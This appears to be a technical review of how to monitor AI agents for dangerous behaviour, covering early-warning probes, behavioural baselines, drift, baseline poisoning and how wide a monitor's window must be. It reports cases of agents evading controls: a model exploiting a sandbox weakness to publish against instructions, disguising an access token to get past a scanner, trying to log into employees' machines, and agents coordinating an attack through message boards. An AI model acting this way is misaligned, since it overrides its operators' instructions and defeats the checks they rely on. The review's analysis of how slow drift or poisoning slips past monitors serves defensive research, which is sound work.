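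De Negri and colleagues report weaker early warning on new sources (bottom row), but much of the decline may come from a misplaced threshold. The threshold was set to allow alarms on 5% of healthy responses, yet fewer than 1% of healthy responses from the new sources raised one. The monitor was therefore much stricter than intended, and its early-warning rates are close to those for familiar prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Recalibrating on healthy responses from the new sources could correct the threshold, but the researchers did not try this.

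Llama's loops also started much earlier on the new prompts, at a median of around token 330 compared with token 1,140 on the familiar ones, which left less time for a warning. The early-warning rate of random alarms fell from 0.34 to 0.14 for the same reason. The Apertus figure is less certain than the others because only 24 of its responses to the new prompts looped.

### The confound of run length

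On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended. A probe that only recognised long responses could therefore raise an alarm before many loops without detecting anything about the loop itself.

There is some evidence that response length accounts for part of the apparent warning. All the probes flag more tokens in healthy responses as those responses get longer. The probes fail to warn on Mistral, whose loops start earliest, at a median of about token 410. On Llama, healthy responses that run long enough reach the level of flags that looping responses show well before the loop starts. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge that their Llama results may partly reflect length.

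The evidence for a real signal is better on Apertus, where length alone can't easily explain why the adapted probes flag looping responses more than healthy ones. Long before a response starts looping, the probes flag a larger share of it than they flag of healthy responses at any of the first 2,048 positions.

It would help to test the probe against a simple alarm that goes off whenever a response grows longer than 95% of healthy responses. If this alarm warned of as many loops as the probe, there would be little reason to use the probe. The study's length-only rule can't replace this test because it goes off only at the last possible token.

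Tests on agents will face the same confound. Dangerous runs may well be longer than harmless ones, since an agent that can't finish its task keeps working and has more time to try something it shouldn't. Operators may reasonably use run length as a risk factor, but a simple timer can track it and would also flag every long harmless run. To show that a monitor adds information beyond run length, researchers should compare runs at the same point. For example, they could take all the runs still going at step 40 and test whether the monitor gives higher scores to those that later contain an episode.

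### Measuring from the end of the run

Most other recent work on early alarms does not mark the onset, so it measures earliness in other ways. *PrefixGuard* is the largest of these studies on agents, with traces from four benchmarks, 17 agent programs and 39 language models. Its monitor needs only a success-or-failure label for each finished run to train. The developer picks a horizon H, and the monitor learns to estimate at each step whether the run will end in failure within the next H steps. If H is infinite, the monitor estimates whether the run will end in failure at any later point.

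*PrefixGuard* fixes its threshold in advance, for a nominal 10% false-alarm rate on successful runs. It measures lead as the share of the run that remains after the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Failures caught, H = 3 | Lead, H = 3 | Failures caught, infinite H | Lead, infinite H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
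| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (use of written skills) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

These results are useful to an operator who wants to stop paying for runs that are going to fail. They also confirm that a detector can have a high catch rate and still raise its alarms late. A simple anomaly detector used for comparison caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left.

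*PrefixGuard* measures an alarm's lead from the end of the run rather than from the onset of the harm. Suppose a customer-service agent cancels the wrong order at step 6 of a 20-step run, and the monitor raises an alarm at step 12. The alarm's lead would be 40% of the run, although it came six steps after the mistake. The reported leads therefore mix warnings with late detections, and separating them requires marking the onset in each run.

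Labelling runs by their final outcome causes a second problem for monitoring dangerous behaviour, because an agent can complete its task by doing something it shouldn't. *PrefixGuard* reports a separate check of 265 successful retail runs, in which 21 broke at least one of five rules, including six that broke the rule on where refunds may go. A monitor trained on outcomes learns to treat such runs as good examples. The Medicare agent's run might also have been labelled a success if the agent had finished its report on medicine spending.

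In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) also train their monitor on final outcomes. They measure earliness by dividing the turn number of the alert by the length of the run, and plot it against accuracy. An operator can adjust one setting, α, to get earlier or more accurate alerts without retraining.

They had three language models read complete failed runs from five datasets (customer support, appointment booking, charity fundraising and two agent benchmarks) and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns received a high rating, and the first of these came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through the run, depending on the dataset. Human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern.

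If that is right, a monitor has little evidence to use in the first half of a typical run. The simplest predictor, which learned to predict the outcome from every point in a run, raised alerts early but was less accurate. On customer support, its best accuracy was 70%, compared with 81% for a predictor that also learned which turns mattered most.

The ratings are open to hindsight bias, because the models rated each run with the information that it had failed. Baidya and colleagues accept that the ratings don't measure how much a monitor could have predicted from each turn. Some highly rated turns may also be the failure itself. Those turns could roughly mark when the failure began, and the same data would then support a test much closer to PREWARN, though the researchers don't use them that way.

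### Forecasting from the first token

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the timing problem by making a single forecast, just after the model produces the first token of a response. A classifier reads the model's activations at that point and predicts whether the finished response will be harmful. At each layer it keeps only the activations that best separate harmful from harmless responses and averages those that rise and fall together. A small neural network then combines the layers into one score.

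This classifier is designed so that nearly every correct alarm comes before the harm. On five safety benchmarks, its F1 ranged from 64 to 79 out of 100 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72 to 83 for Qwen3-8B. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, the average F1 was 42 to 59 for Llama and 59 to 72 for Qwen.

Some of these scores are based on very few cases. On one benchmark, the classifier reached 98.9% accuracy on Qwen's responses, but so did a text classifier that flagged nothing. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful, where the classifier caught the harmful response and raised one false alarm. The F1 of 83 is evidently an average over the harmful and harmless classes. Wang and colleagues also use a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of setting it to give a chosen false-alarm rate, so an operator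 can't tell from the results how many false alarms to expect.

The method probably has limited use for agents. Many of the prompts in these benchmarks are harmful requests, so the classifier is partly predicting whether the model will refuse, which may well be determined by the first token. When agents start misbehaving only partway through a task, as those in the July attack did, the first token may contain no sign of it.

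Even studies that mark the onset disagree about how to score early alarms. De Negri and colleagues note that the evaluation of Qwen3Guard counts an alarm as a hit only if it falls within the first unsafe sentence, not before it. A study of hallucination detectors counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. These rules are reasonable for testing detection, but they penalise early alarms, which a warning signal is supposed to give. *PreAct-Bench* cuts its runs off before the unethical act, so every alarm is early, but it sets no limit on false alarms.

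### What a prospective test would need

None of this work tests whether a monitor warns of real dangerous episodes. OpenAI's replay of the July attack comes closest, but it used only one known incident. A prospective test would set everything in advance and then wait for new episodes.

The developer would need to define what counts as an onset before collecting any runs, for example the first successful use of credentials that nobody gave the agent. At least two people should mark the onsets without seeing the monitor's scores. PREWARN's results depended heavily on the labels. On the new prompts, the frozen Apertus probe had an early-warning rate of 0.58 and a median alarm 68 tokens before the onset when scored against Claude Sonnet 5's labels. After human reviewers corrected the labels, the rate was 0.46 and the median alarm came 33 tokens after the onset. Only one person reviewed each response,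 so it is unknown how much a second reviewer would have changed the result. For agents, where the onset is harder to place, the developer should also report results for an earlier and a later plausible onset.

The test also needs a limit on how early an alarm may come. PREWARN's early-warning rate gives full credit to any alarm before the onset, however early. That is tolerable within a 4,096-token response, but an alarm twelve weeks before an attack might be unrelated to it. Seizure researchers specify in advance the period in which a seizure must follow the alarm.

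The lead between the signal and the harm also has to be long enough for a response. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a lead of 172 tokens is about three and a half seconds, which is enough for an automatic stop but not for a human reviewer. A median lead doesn't show how often the warning came too late, so the developer should report the share of episodes in which the lead exceeded the time needed to respond.

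The harmless runs used for comparison should come from the same deployment and include long runs, impossible tasks and tasks where the agent meets several refusals. The monitor should outperform random alarms, alarms based only on elapsed time, and the company's ordinary security alerts. In July those alerts gave two weeks' notice, so a new monitor would have to improve on that.

Stopping runs would spoil the test, so the monitor has to run silently and let each episode finish. This is acceptable only in an isolated environment with nothing real to damage. OpenAI mistakenly thought it had such an environment in July, so this condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

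The hardest constraint is likely to be the number of episodes. If a monitor warned of 12 out of 20 independent episodes, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from 36% to 81%. That would rule out a chance rate of 25%, but the range would be too wide for an operator to know how much to rely on the monitor. The 700 agents that joined the July attack would count as only one or two episodes, because they shared a plan. If one run in 10,000 contained an episode, collecting 20 would take about 200,000 runs. Developers will probably have to provoke most of their test episodes with impossible tasks and planted weaknesses, and a monitor that warns of provoked episodes may still miss the ones that arise in ordinary use.

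## How a baseline is built and how closely to fit it to one deployment

The company in the running example could judge its coding agent, bank assistant and research agent against one shared baseline, or fit a separate baseline to each. A shared baseline is ready from the first run but doesn't account for differences between deployments. Separate baselines do, but they take time to build, and the operator may have to rebuild one whenever its deployment changes.

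Denied tool calls make a convenient example. These are calls that the surrounding system refuses, usually because the agent lacks permission. Suppose the company's deployments average 2 denied calls per run. The bank assistant averages only 0.1, and a newly deployed coding agent will turn out to average 6. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier counts.)

### Fixed rules

The most general option needs no behavioural data. The operator writes down what agents may do, and any breach counts as a deviation. Typical rules list the permitted tools and network addresses, cap the size of a payment, or limit a run to ten denied calls. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends lists of permitted actions over lists of forbidden ones. That seems right, because a list of forbidden actions covers only the dangers somebody thought of.

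Fixed rules work from the first run, and a reviewer can see at once why an alarm went off. They fail when an agent does harm through permitted actions. A list of permitted tools, for example, would have missed the first message board in May 2026, which agents built using access OpenAI had given them.

A single numerical limit also rarely suits every deployment. A limit of ten denied calls would often flag the coding agent and almost never flag the bank assistant. Fixed limits miss slow changes too. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, warns that gradual drift can add up to a large change without crossing a fixed limit.

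### Pooled and peer-group baselines

With a pooled baseline, a run deviates if it is rare among past runs from all the company's deployments. For example, if 99% of past runs had at most 12 denied calls, the monitor might raise an alarm at 13. The coding agent would then cause most of the alarms during normal work, while the bank assistant could have 4 denied calls in a run, forty times its average, without raising one. Pooling therefore produces false alarms in noisy deployments and missed deviations in quiet ones. The baseline also depends on how many runs each deployment supplies, so if most of the company's traffic is coding, it will mostly describe coding.

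A peer-group baseline pools data only from similar deployments, such as all of a company's coding agents. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes this as part of a common format for recording and analysing what agents do. It adapts the tools that security teams already use to spot unusual behaviour by employees. Sharif submitted AEBA as an individual in April 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard. It contains no test results and had a stated expiry date of 17 October 2026.

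AEBA gives each event a deviation score between 0 and 1. The score combines how fast the agent is acting, what mix of events it produces, how likely its choice of tool is, and how well the event fits the behaviour of the agent's peers. Implementers choose the weights.

The weak point of comparing a deployment with its peers is deciding which deployments are peers. A coding agent that edits a website may behave quite differently from one that maintains production servers. An agent could also claim membership of a group with looser standards, so Sharif requires a recognised authority to sign each membership list. Copies of one model working on similar tasks may well find the same improper shortcut, and if most of them take it, the shortcut will become part of the baseline. This would have been less of a problem in the July attack on Hugging Face, because only a small share of the agents used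 the main message board and comparison with peers could still have singled them out.

### Per-deployment baselines

With a per-deployment baseline, a run deviates if it is unusual for that deployment, whatever other agents do. Thirteen denied calls might then be acceptable from the coding agent, while four from the bank assistant would raise an alarm.

AWS recommends building such a baseline for each agent from measures such as how often it selects each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes, how often it escalates to a human and how often it completes its task. Sharif gives an invented example of how this could expose an attack. A shop's agent normally makes 95% of its payments through one provider, pays around $40 at a time and produces eight events a minute. An attacker then gets it to attempt repeated payments of $5,000 to a new recipient through a different provider, at thirty events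 a minute. A treasury agent might do much of this legitimately, but for the shop's agent every part of it is odd. (It is an easy case, and a simple cap on payments would catch it too.)

Per-deployment baselines fail when the deployment is too new to have a history, and they give little protection when the history is very varied. If a research agent visits hundreds of unrelated sites each week, almost no site looks unusual against its baseline. Sharif concedes that AEBA cannot detect an agent whose malicious behaviour always stays within its baseline.

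### Partial pooling

The operator doesn't have to choose between the population and the deployment. Partial pooling starts from the population's average and moves towards the deployment's own average as runs accumulate. In its simplest form:

estimate = (k × population average + n × deployment average) / (k + n)

Here n is the number of runs observed in the new deployment, and k is the weight given to the population average, measured in runs. With k = 20, the population's average of 2 denied calls per run counts as much as 20 runs of the new deployment. If the coding agent averages 6 denied calls per run over its first 5 runs, its estimate is (40 + 30) / 25 = 2.8. If it still averages 6 after 100 runs, the estimate is (40 + 600) / 120 = 5.3.

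| Runs observed | Weight of own data | Estimate, coding agent (own average 6) | Estimate, bank assistant (own average 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 20% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 50% | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 83% | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 96% | 5.8 | 0.2 |

The estimate is 2.8, even though the observations so far average 6, because five runs are weak evidence. An average of 6 could come from five runs with about 6 denied calls each, or from runs with 2, 1, 3, 2 and 22. In the second case the deployment is probably ordinary and one run was strange. If that run was a dangerous episode, a baseline fitted only to the deployment's own data would count it as normal behaviour. Partial pooling delays the decision until there is enough data to tell the two cases apart.

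However, the estimate is wrong for a while if the deployment really is unusual. The coding agent gets too many alarms in its first weeks. The bank assistant gets too few, because after five runs the estimate is still 1.6 denied calls per run, sixteen times the true average. Too few alarms is the worse error when monitoring for dangerous behaviour, because nobody notices it.

How long this lasts depends on k. In the standard statistical treatment, k is the variance between runs of the same deployment divided by the variance between deployment averages. If these variances are 20 and 1, k is 20, but a deployment that averages 6 then lies four standard deviations from the population average and should almost never occur. A company that has such deployments should use a smaller k. If the variance between deployment averages is 5, k is 4 and the estimate after five runs is already 4.2.

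Starting from a peer group helps more than adjusting k. If the company's other coding agents average 5.5 denied calls, the new agent's baseline starts at 5.5 and reaches 5.6 after five runs, even with k = 20. Partial pooling works best when the population average is a reasonable first guess, and the average of a mix of coding agents and bank assistants isn't a reasonable guess for either type.

To set a threshold, the operator also needs an estimate of how much runs vary around the average, and can pool that estimate in the same way. But some quantities differ so much between roles that pooling them makes little sense.

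### The cold start

A monitor has a cold-start problem when a deployment is new, because there is no history from which to build a baseline. The best available example comes from agentnorm, a small open-source package for monitoring agents. According to the *agentnorm* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, its developer fitted five detectors on one population and then tested them on harmless runs of a real agent that was not in the fitting data. Every run raised at least one alarm.

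| Detector | What it flags | Harmless runs with an alarm | What the developer recommends for a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Far more data returned than usual | 0% | Partial pooling |
| Sequence | An unusual order of tool calls | 0% | Partial pooling |
| Scope | Access to another customer's data | 0% | A fixed permission check |
| Novel tool | A tool this agent has not used before | 100% | Partial pooling |
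| Rate | An unusual number of calls per run | 54% | No alarms until it has enough history |

The novel-tool detector failed because every tool is new to a new agent. The rate detector failed because the number of calls in a run depends heavily on the job. In the developer's example, a triage agent makes three calls and a reporting agent makes forty. The volume detector, which already used partial pooling, raised no alarms. After the developer changed the novel-tool detector and silenced the rate detector, no harmless run raised an alarm.

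This is better evidence of the problem than of the solution. The test is self-reported and covers one deployment and tens of runs. If there were 30 runs, zero alarms would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%. The volume detector may also have raised no alarms because it rarely raises any. In a separate test on synthetic runs, with a false-alarm budget of 1% for all five detectors together, the package caught only 4.8% of runs in which one tool result was ten times its usual size. A detector that insensitive would probably raise no alarms on most new agents, with or without partial pooling. The developer did not compare the partially pooled version with a fully pooled one.

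Silencing detectors also means that some abnormal runs are missed. According to agentnorm's PyPI page, the five detectors caught 98.7% of synthetic runs with three extra tool calls on agents with a history, and every run that repeated the same call ten times. On a new agent version they caught none of either kind in 1,000 runs, because the rate and sequence detectors were silent. (The page elsewhere lists the sequence detector among those that pool, so it isn't entirely clear how that detector treats new agents.) In agentnorm, any change to the prompt, the model or the available tools starts a new baseline. The developer says that agent versions change weekly, so a frequently updated agent could run much of the time with some detectors silent.

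Pooling the novel-tool detector may create its own gap. If the monitor treats a tool as familiar because other agents use it, a new bank assistant could open a command line without raising an alarm, since the coding agent does so all day. The developer gives no formula for the pooling, so the size of this gap is hard to judge.

Fixed rules look more attractive in this setting than they did earlier. The scope detector needs no history, because it checks whether the agent is allowed to see a customer's data, not whether it usually does. It also caught a real problem on the developer's own platform, where a run for one customer had returned another customer's data because the model could set the parameter identifying the customer to any value. For a new deployment, a few such checks are probably more useful than any statistical baseline.

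### Baselines learned from past traces

An average of denied calls is a very crude description of how an agent works. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns a much richer one from an agent's past tool calls. Its detector uses the order of the calls and their inputs and outputs, which an operator can record on the network without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of the test agents in TraceAegis sends patients to hospital departments. It looks up valid symptom keywords, uses a triage tool to find suitable departments, and fetches a checklist from each. TraceAegis first assigns every tool to a level according to where it appears in past traces. The keyword lookup is on the first level, the triage tool on the second, and the departments' checklist tools on the third. Tools on the same level may appear in any order, so the agent can fetch either the orthopaedics or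 the psychiatry checklist first.

TraceAegis then splits each trace into small units. A visit to both departments becomes one path to orthopaedics and another to psychiatry. A language model extracts a rule from each unit and merges similar rules, for instance into one that sends patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. When a new trace arrives, the detector first checks whether each unit has appeared before. If they all have, a language model checks whether the conditions of the matching rules hold. Fetching a checklist before consulting the triage tool fails the first check because the steps are out of order. Sending a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat fails the second because the symptom doesn't meet the rule's conditions.

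Liu and colleagues tested this on the hospital agent and on a procurement agent that routes purchase requests. When DeepSeek-V3 judged the traces without a learned baseline, F1 was 0.850 on the hospital agent and 0.842 on the procurement agent. With a learned baseline and the same model, F1 was 0.965 and 0.932. The published figures imply a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each agent, with 10 false alarms on the hospital agent and 21 on the procurement agent. At those rates, the company from earlier would get roughly 330 to 700 false alarms on its 9,950 harmless runs. That is a lot for a human team to review, but it might be acceptable if another automated reviewer read the alarms first.

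A per-deployment baseline that represents the history badly can be worse than none. When the researchers skipped the step that splits traces into units, F1 on the hospital agent fell to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. With no baseline, the same models scored 0.850 and 0.865. The rules produced without the splitting step mixed up visits to several departments and left out some of the conditions.

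Both test agents follow a nearly fixed workflow, where this approach should do best. The new tool orders in the benchmark's abnormal set are all malicious by design, so a detector scores better by flagging anything unfamiliar. But a coding agent regularly does harmless things in an order it has never used before, and TraceAegis would presumably flag many of them. The researchers also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, and it caught 132 of 140 planted changes to the normal sequence of steps. That agent also follows a fixed sequence of stages, and the researchers don't report how many of its ordinary runs raised an alarm.

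### Baselines written from purpose and permissions

An operator can also write a baseline before the agent has done anything. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) calls this kind of baseline an Intent Profile. A language model extracts it from the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role, and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organisation's policies override the role description, which overrides the configuration. The profile states the agent's purpose, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use and under what conditions, the data it may access, and what it must refuse or escalate.

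A deviation is therefore any behaviour that doesn't fit the profile, even if the agent has permission for it. For example, analysing a malicious prompt is normal for a security agent but abnormal for a travel planner.

The researchers tested the profile on two benchmarks. The first contains 887 synthetic requests to 35 synthetic agents, and a classifier labels each request as benign, out of scope, abusive (a deliberate attempt to misuse the agent for something else) or malicious. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes. The second is AgentDojo, an existing benchmark in which four simulated agents work on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers hide instructions in the content the agents read. The monitor reads each finished run and must determine whether an attack succeeded.

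| What the monitor knows about the agent | Macro-F1, synthetic requests | AUROC, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 0.843 |
| Original documents or configuration | 45% | 0.897 |
| Intent Profile | 79% | 0.949 |

On the synthetic requests, the original documents contained everything in the profile, so the 34-point gain came from organising the information rather than adding to it. Most of the improvement was in recognising out-of-scope requests, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%. An F1 of 8% suggests that the classifier hardly used the documents it had, and better instructions might have closed part of the gap without a profile. The results may also be biased, because MAI-Thinking-1 both wrote the profiles and decided which samples were clear enough to stay in the benchmark.

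The AgentDojo result is better evidence because the simulated environment determines whether an attack succeeded and the researchers did not design the benchmark. The AUROC rises with each step from no information to raw configuration to profile, which is the closest result so far to a direct measurement of what deployment-specific information adds. Also testing the monitor with another agent's profile would have separated the benefit of fitting the baseline to the deployment from the benefit of having any well-organised description of acceptable behaviour.

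The researchers also compared the profile with AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor that uses the user's current request as its standard. This is a narrower baseline than a deployment's, since it changes with every run. AlignmentCheck had a lower AUROC than the profile, at 0.909. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, however, its precision was 96%, compared with 76% for the profile, and its recall was only two points lower. Those figures imply false alarms on about 1% of the runs without a successful attack, compared with about 9% for the profile. But 0.5 seems to be a poor threshold for the profile. Across all thresholds, the profile caught more of the successful attacks at most false-alarm rates, and it did particularly well at low ones. An operator who can recalibrate the threshold would therefore probably do better with the profile. AlignmentCheck would also be less useful against a user who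 asks the agent for something outside its role. The benchmark doesn't test this, because every user request in it is legitimate.

Neither false-alarm figure gives much information about ordinary work, because only 97 of the 10,536 AgentDojo runs contained no attack and nearly all the other negatives were attacks that failed.

The wording of a written baseline affects how well it works. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding assistants that compares each user prompt with example sentences of good and bad practice. When the examples were general maxims, such as advice to verify before claiming success, the AUROC on 100 synthetic prompts was 0.51, no better than guessing. Rewriting them as concrete first-person descriptions of actions raised it to 0.79. Wang recommends writing new examples for each field of work, such as law or medicine. The evidence is thin, because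 Wang tuned later improvements on the same 100 prompts and reports an AUROC of 0.83 on separate data in the abstract but describes those results as still to come in the evaluation section.

A written baseline avoids the cold start, but it describes what is permitted rather than what is usual. The bank assistant's job includes looking up customers, so its written profile would allow forty lookups a day and might also allow four thousand. Only a history of its activity shows that four thousand is unusual. But a history can't show that something an agent has been doing since its first day is forbidden, so operators who can build both kinds of baseline should use both.

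### Keeping a baseline current

Normal behaviour changes as users find new tasks and developers add tools, so AWS says a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends a rolling baseline, which drops old data as new data arrives. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable agents.

A rolling baseline can absorb a slow escalation. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the coding agent's weekly average of denied calls is more than 25% above the previous week's, and the average rises by 20% every week. After eight weeks the average has gone from 6 to almost 26 without an alarm. With the baseline frozen at 6, the monitor would have raised one in the second week. AWS's guidance recommends rolling updates partly to maintain sensitivity to real anomalies, but doesn't discuss this problem.

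Sharif's AEBA requires two baselines, a rolling one that covers about 24 hours and a long-term one that covers about 90 days. The monitor compares behaviour with both, and a large gap between the two baselines is itself a reason for an alarm. This would catch the escalation described above. But if the 90-day window also moves forward, a slower escalation can still go undetected. A daily average that grows by 2% a week stays only about 15% above its 90-day average, yet almost triples in a year. To catch that, the operator needs to keep at least one older baseline that never updates and have someone compare current behaviour with it from time to time.

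Sudden changes need different treatment, because an agent's behaviour may shift overnight for legitimate reasons when the company installs a new model version. AEBA requires signed records of such changes, so that the monitor can raise an alarm when behaviour shifts abruptly without one. This is a sensible way to detect tampering. It is less helpful if the new version itself is the problem, because the shift then has a signed record and doesn't trigger this alarm, even though the operator should examine it.

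Resetting the baseline at each new version, as agentnorm does, has the same weakness. It prevents a flood of alarms after each update, but if the new version misuses its tools from the start, that misuse becomes part of the baseline. The operator could instead treat the old version as the population and partially pool the new version's data with it. The new version then has a provisional baseline, and a large difference between versions shows up in its first runs. Nobody appears to have tested this on agents.

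Human feedback can also update a baseline, but it needs a safeguard. Nautilus Compass multiplies an example's weight by 0.7 when a user marks an alarm it triggered as false, and by 1.1 when the alarm is confirmed. The system adopts the new weights automatically only if they raise its AUROC on a fixed set of labelled prompts by more than 0.005. This check protects against careless feedback as long as the fixed set covers the dangers that matter.

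### When the history contains misbehaviour

Every baseline learned from history assumes that the history was mostly harmless. The July attack shows how this assumption can fail. Agents had been using the message boards since May, so a per-deployment baseline fitted to that test in June would have included the boards as normal behaviour. The longer the baseline period, the more normal they would have looked. The first message would have been a deviation from a written baseline that allowed the store only for installing software.

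Nobody in that case was trying to mislead a monitor, but an attacker could. In what Sharif calls baseline poisoning, an attacker shifts an agent's behaviour in steps too small to raise an alarm until the harmful behaviour looks ordinary. The draft's defences are the long-term baseline and the comparison with peers, which an attacker who controls only one agent can't easily shift.

Some learning methods are more vulnerable than others to bad traces. TraceAegis never discards a relation between tools once it has found one. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model of the agent grows consistently, but it also means that a bad early trace could have a permanent effect. A tool can't sit lower in the hierarchy than its earliest position in any past trace allows, so one run in which the procurement agent submitted a request before checking its category might make that order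 acceptable from then on. The rules about conditions are somewhat safer, because the language model that merges them is instructed to keep what appears in most instances and drop outliers. The researchers trained only on normal traces and didn't test either effect.

Robust statistics, such as the median, help when misbehaviour is rare. In the earlier example of runs with 2, 1, 3, 2 and 22 denied calls, the average is 6 but the median is 2, so the strange run would not shift a baseline built on the median. Robust statistics would not help with a habit that most runs share, such as a shortcut the model takes whenever a task is impossible. To catch such a habit, someone has to read a sample of the traces before they enter the baseline. This is manageable for a hundred short runs, but much less so when a single trace is millions of tokens long.

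## How long a monitor must watch

Widening the run window lets a monitor read more of each run, which helps when no single step looks wrong. The main drawback is the extra computing power. If nobody yet knows what is normal for the deployment, it helps to lengthen the baseline period and collect more runs, though this takes time.

### Steps that look acceptable one by one

The best-known case for reading whole runs comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It describes a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods, and that had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about two months earlier. When this model met a restriction in its environment, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas previous models usually stopped and returned to the user.

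In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's public rules, which called for posting results on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then published the results. In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the token to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

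*SafetyDrift* (2026) defines this idea formally. A run drifts if every action is safe given its immediate context, but the run as a whole breaks a safety rule. Reading an internal document is safe, and so is sending an email. But if the document contains passwords, reading it and then sending an email may leak them.

The disguised-token case is a weaker argument for reading whole runs than it first appears. The model said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the scanner, so a monitor that read the reasoning at that one step could have caught it. Even without the reasoning, a few steps might have been enough, because most of the evidence is in the blocked attempt and the retry.

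A wider window matters more when the related steps are far apart. If the user sets a restriction at step 3 and the agent breaks it at step 900, a monitor that reads only the last fifty steps has no record of the restriction. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs. Agents may therefore break early instructions most often in long runs, where a short window no longer contains them.

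OpenAI paused internal access to the model after these incidents. It built new tests from them, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and that everything they missed was low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

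The replay is weak evidence that the monitor works. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, the share of bad actions caught or the false-alarm rate. It designed the safeguards in response to these same incidents, so they should do better here than on new ones. The model doesn't always misbehave the same way when it repeats a task, and sometimes it may not misbehave at all. Because OpenAI didn't compare the monitor with one that reads a few steps at a time, the replay doesn't show how much the wider window helped.

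Calling the missed cases "low severity" also seems too lenient. In one, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out.

### Harm spread over several runs

Even a monitor that reads whole runs can miss a harm spread across several runs. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives the example of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. An agent carried out roughly 80–90% of a multi-stage intrusion after the attackers convinced it, over many sessions, that it was doing authorised security testing.

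A monitor can lose much of its recall on harder scenarios even when one language model reads the complete log of all the sessions. Azarafrooz tested such a monitor, and one that judged each session separately, on two sets of 54 scenarios, some with attacks and some harmless. The harder set includes 12 scenarios that a monitor can't recognise from any single session. Both monitors lost about half their recall when they moved from the easier set to the harder one, even though the full log fitted comfortably within the model's input limit.

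The only monitor that kept its recall on both sets stored up to 50 of the most suspicious fragments and passed them to the same language model. This suggests that choosing what to store may matter more than reading everything. But Azarafrooz, who works at Intrinsec AI, designed both the benchmark and this monitor, and tested only Anthropic's models with first-draft prompts. Each set also has so few attacks that a handful of cases could change the result.

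*Magnet* (2026) stores even less. Experts list the capabilities that someone would need for a given harm. For each session, the monitor records a 1 for every capability the session supplied and a 0 for the rest. It then combines a user's sessions so that any capability supplied once stays at 1, which means hundreds of harmless sessions can't average out a suspicious one. But unless old entries expire, the record can only grow, and a busy, innocent user will presumably collect many of the capabilities. *Magnet* recommends tracking intent separately, which should help.

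The operator also has to decide which runs belong together. Grouping them by user would catch someone who splits a request over many sessions, but it would not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which worked on separate tasks and shared only the package store. Azarafrooz points out that files, databases and job queues can carry information from one session to the next. A sensible rule might be to group runs that can write to the same place.

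### The cost of reading more

The amount a monitor must read grows quickly if it starts from the beginning at each check. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) had to rerun language-model guards on every partial record to see how they judged a run as it developed. In a run of 200 steps of equal length, a monitor that reads each step once reads 200 steps. A monitor that rereads the whole run after every step reads 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100, about a hundred times as many. Checking after every tenth step cuts this to 2,100, but an alarm can then come up to nine steps late.

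Activation probes avoid most of this computation if the developer builds them into the agent. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measures a monitor that rereads the conversation in a separate pass, so it needs more computation as the conversation gets longer. The researchers call this amount an upper bound on what a built-in probe would need.

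A wider window can also reduce accuracy. Language models tend to miss dangerous actions more often when the record is very long, especially actions in the middle. An operator would probably do best to combine a low-compute check of recent steps with an occasional review of the whole run.

### Adding up weak evidence

Some changes, such as one extra denied call, are too small to notice in a single run but might be meaningful if they recur in every run. To find them, a monitor can carry a running score from one run to the next instead of rereading old records. The standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

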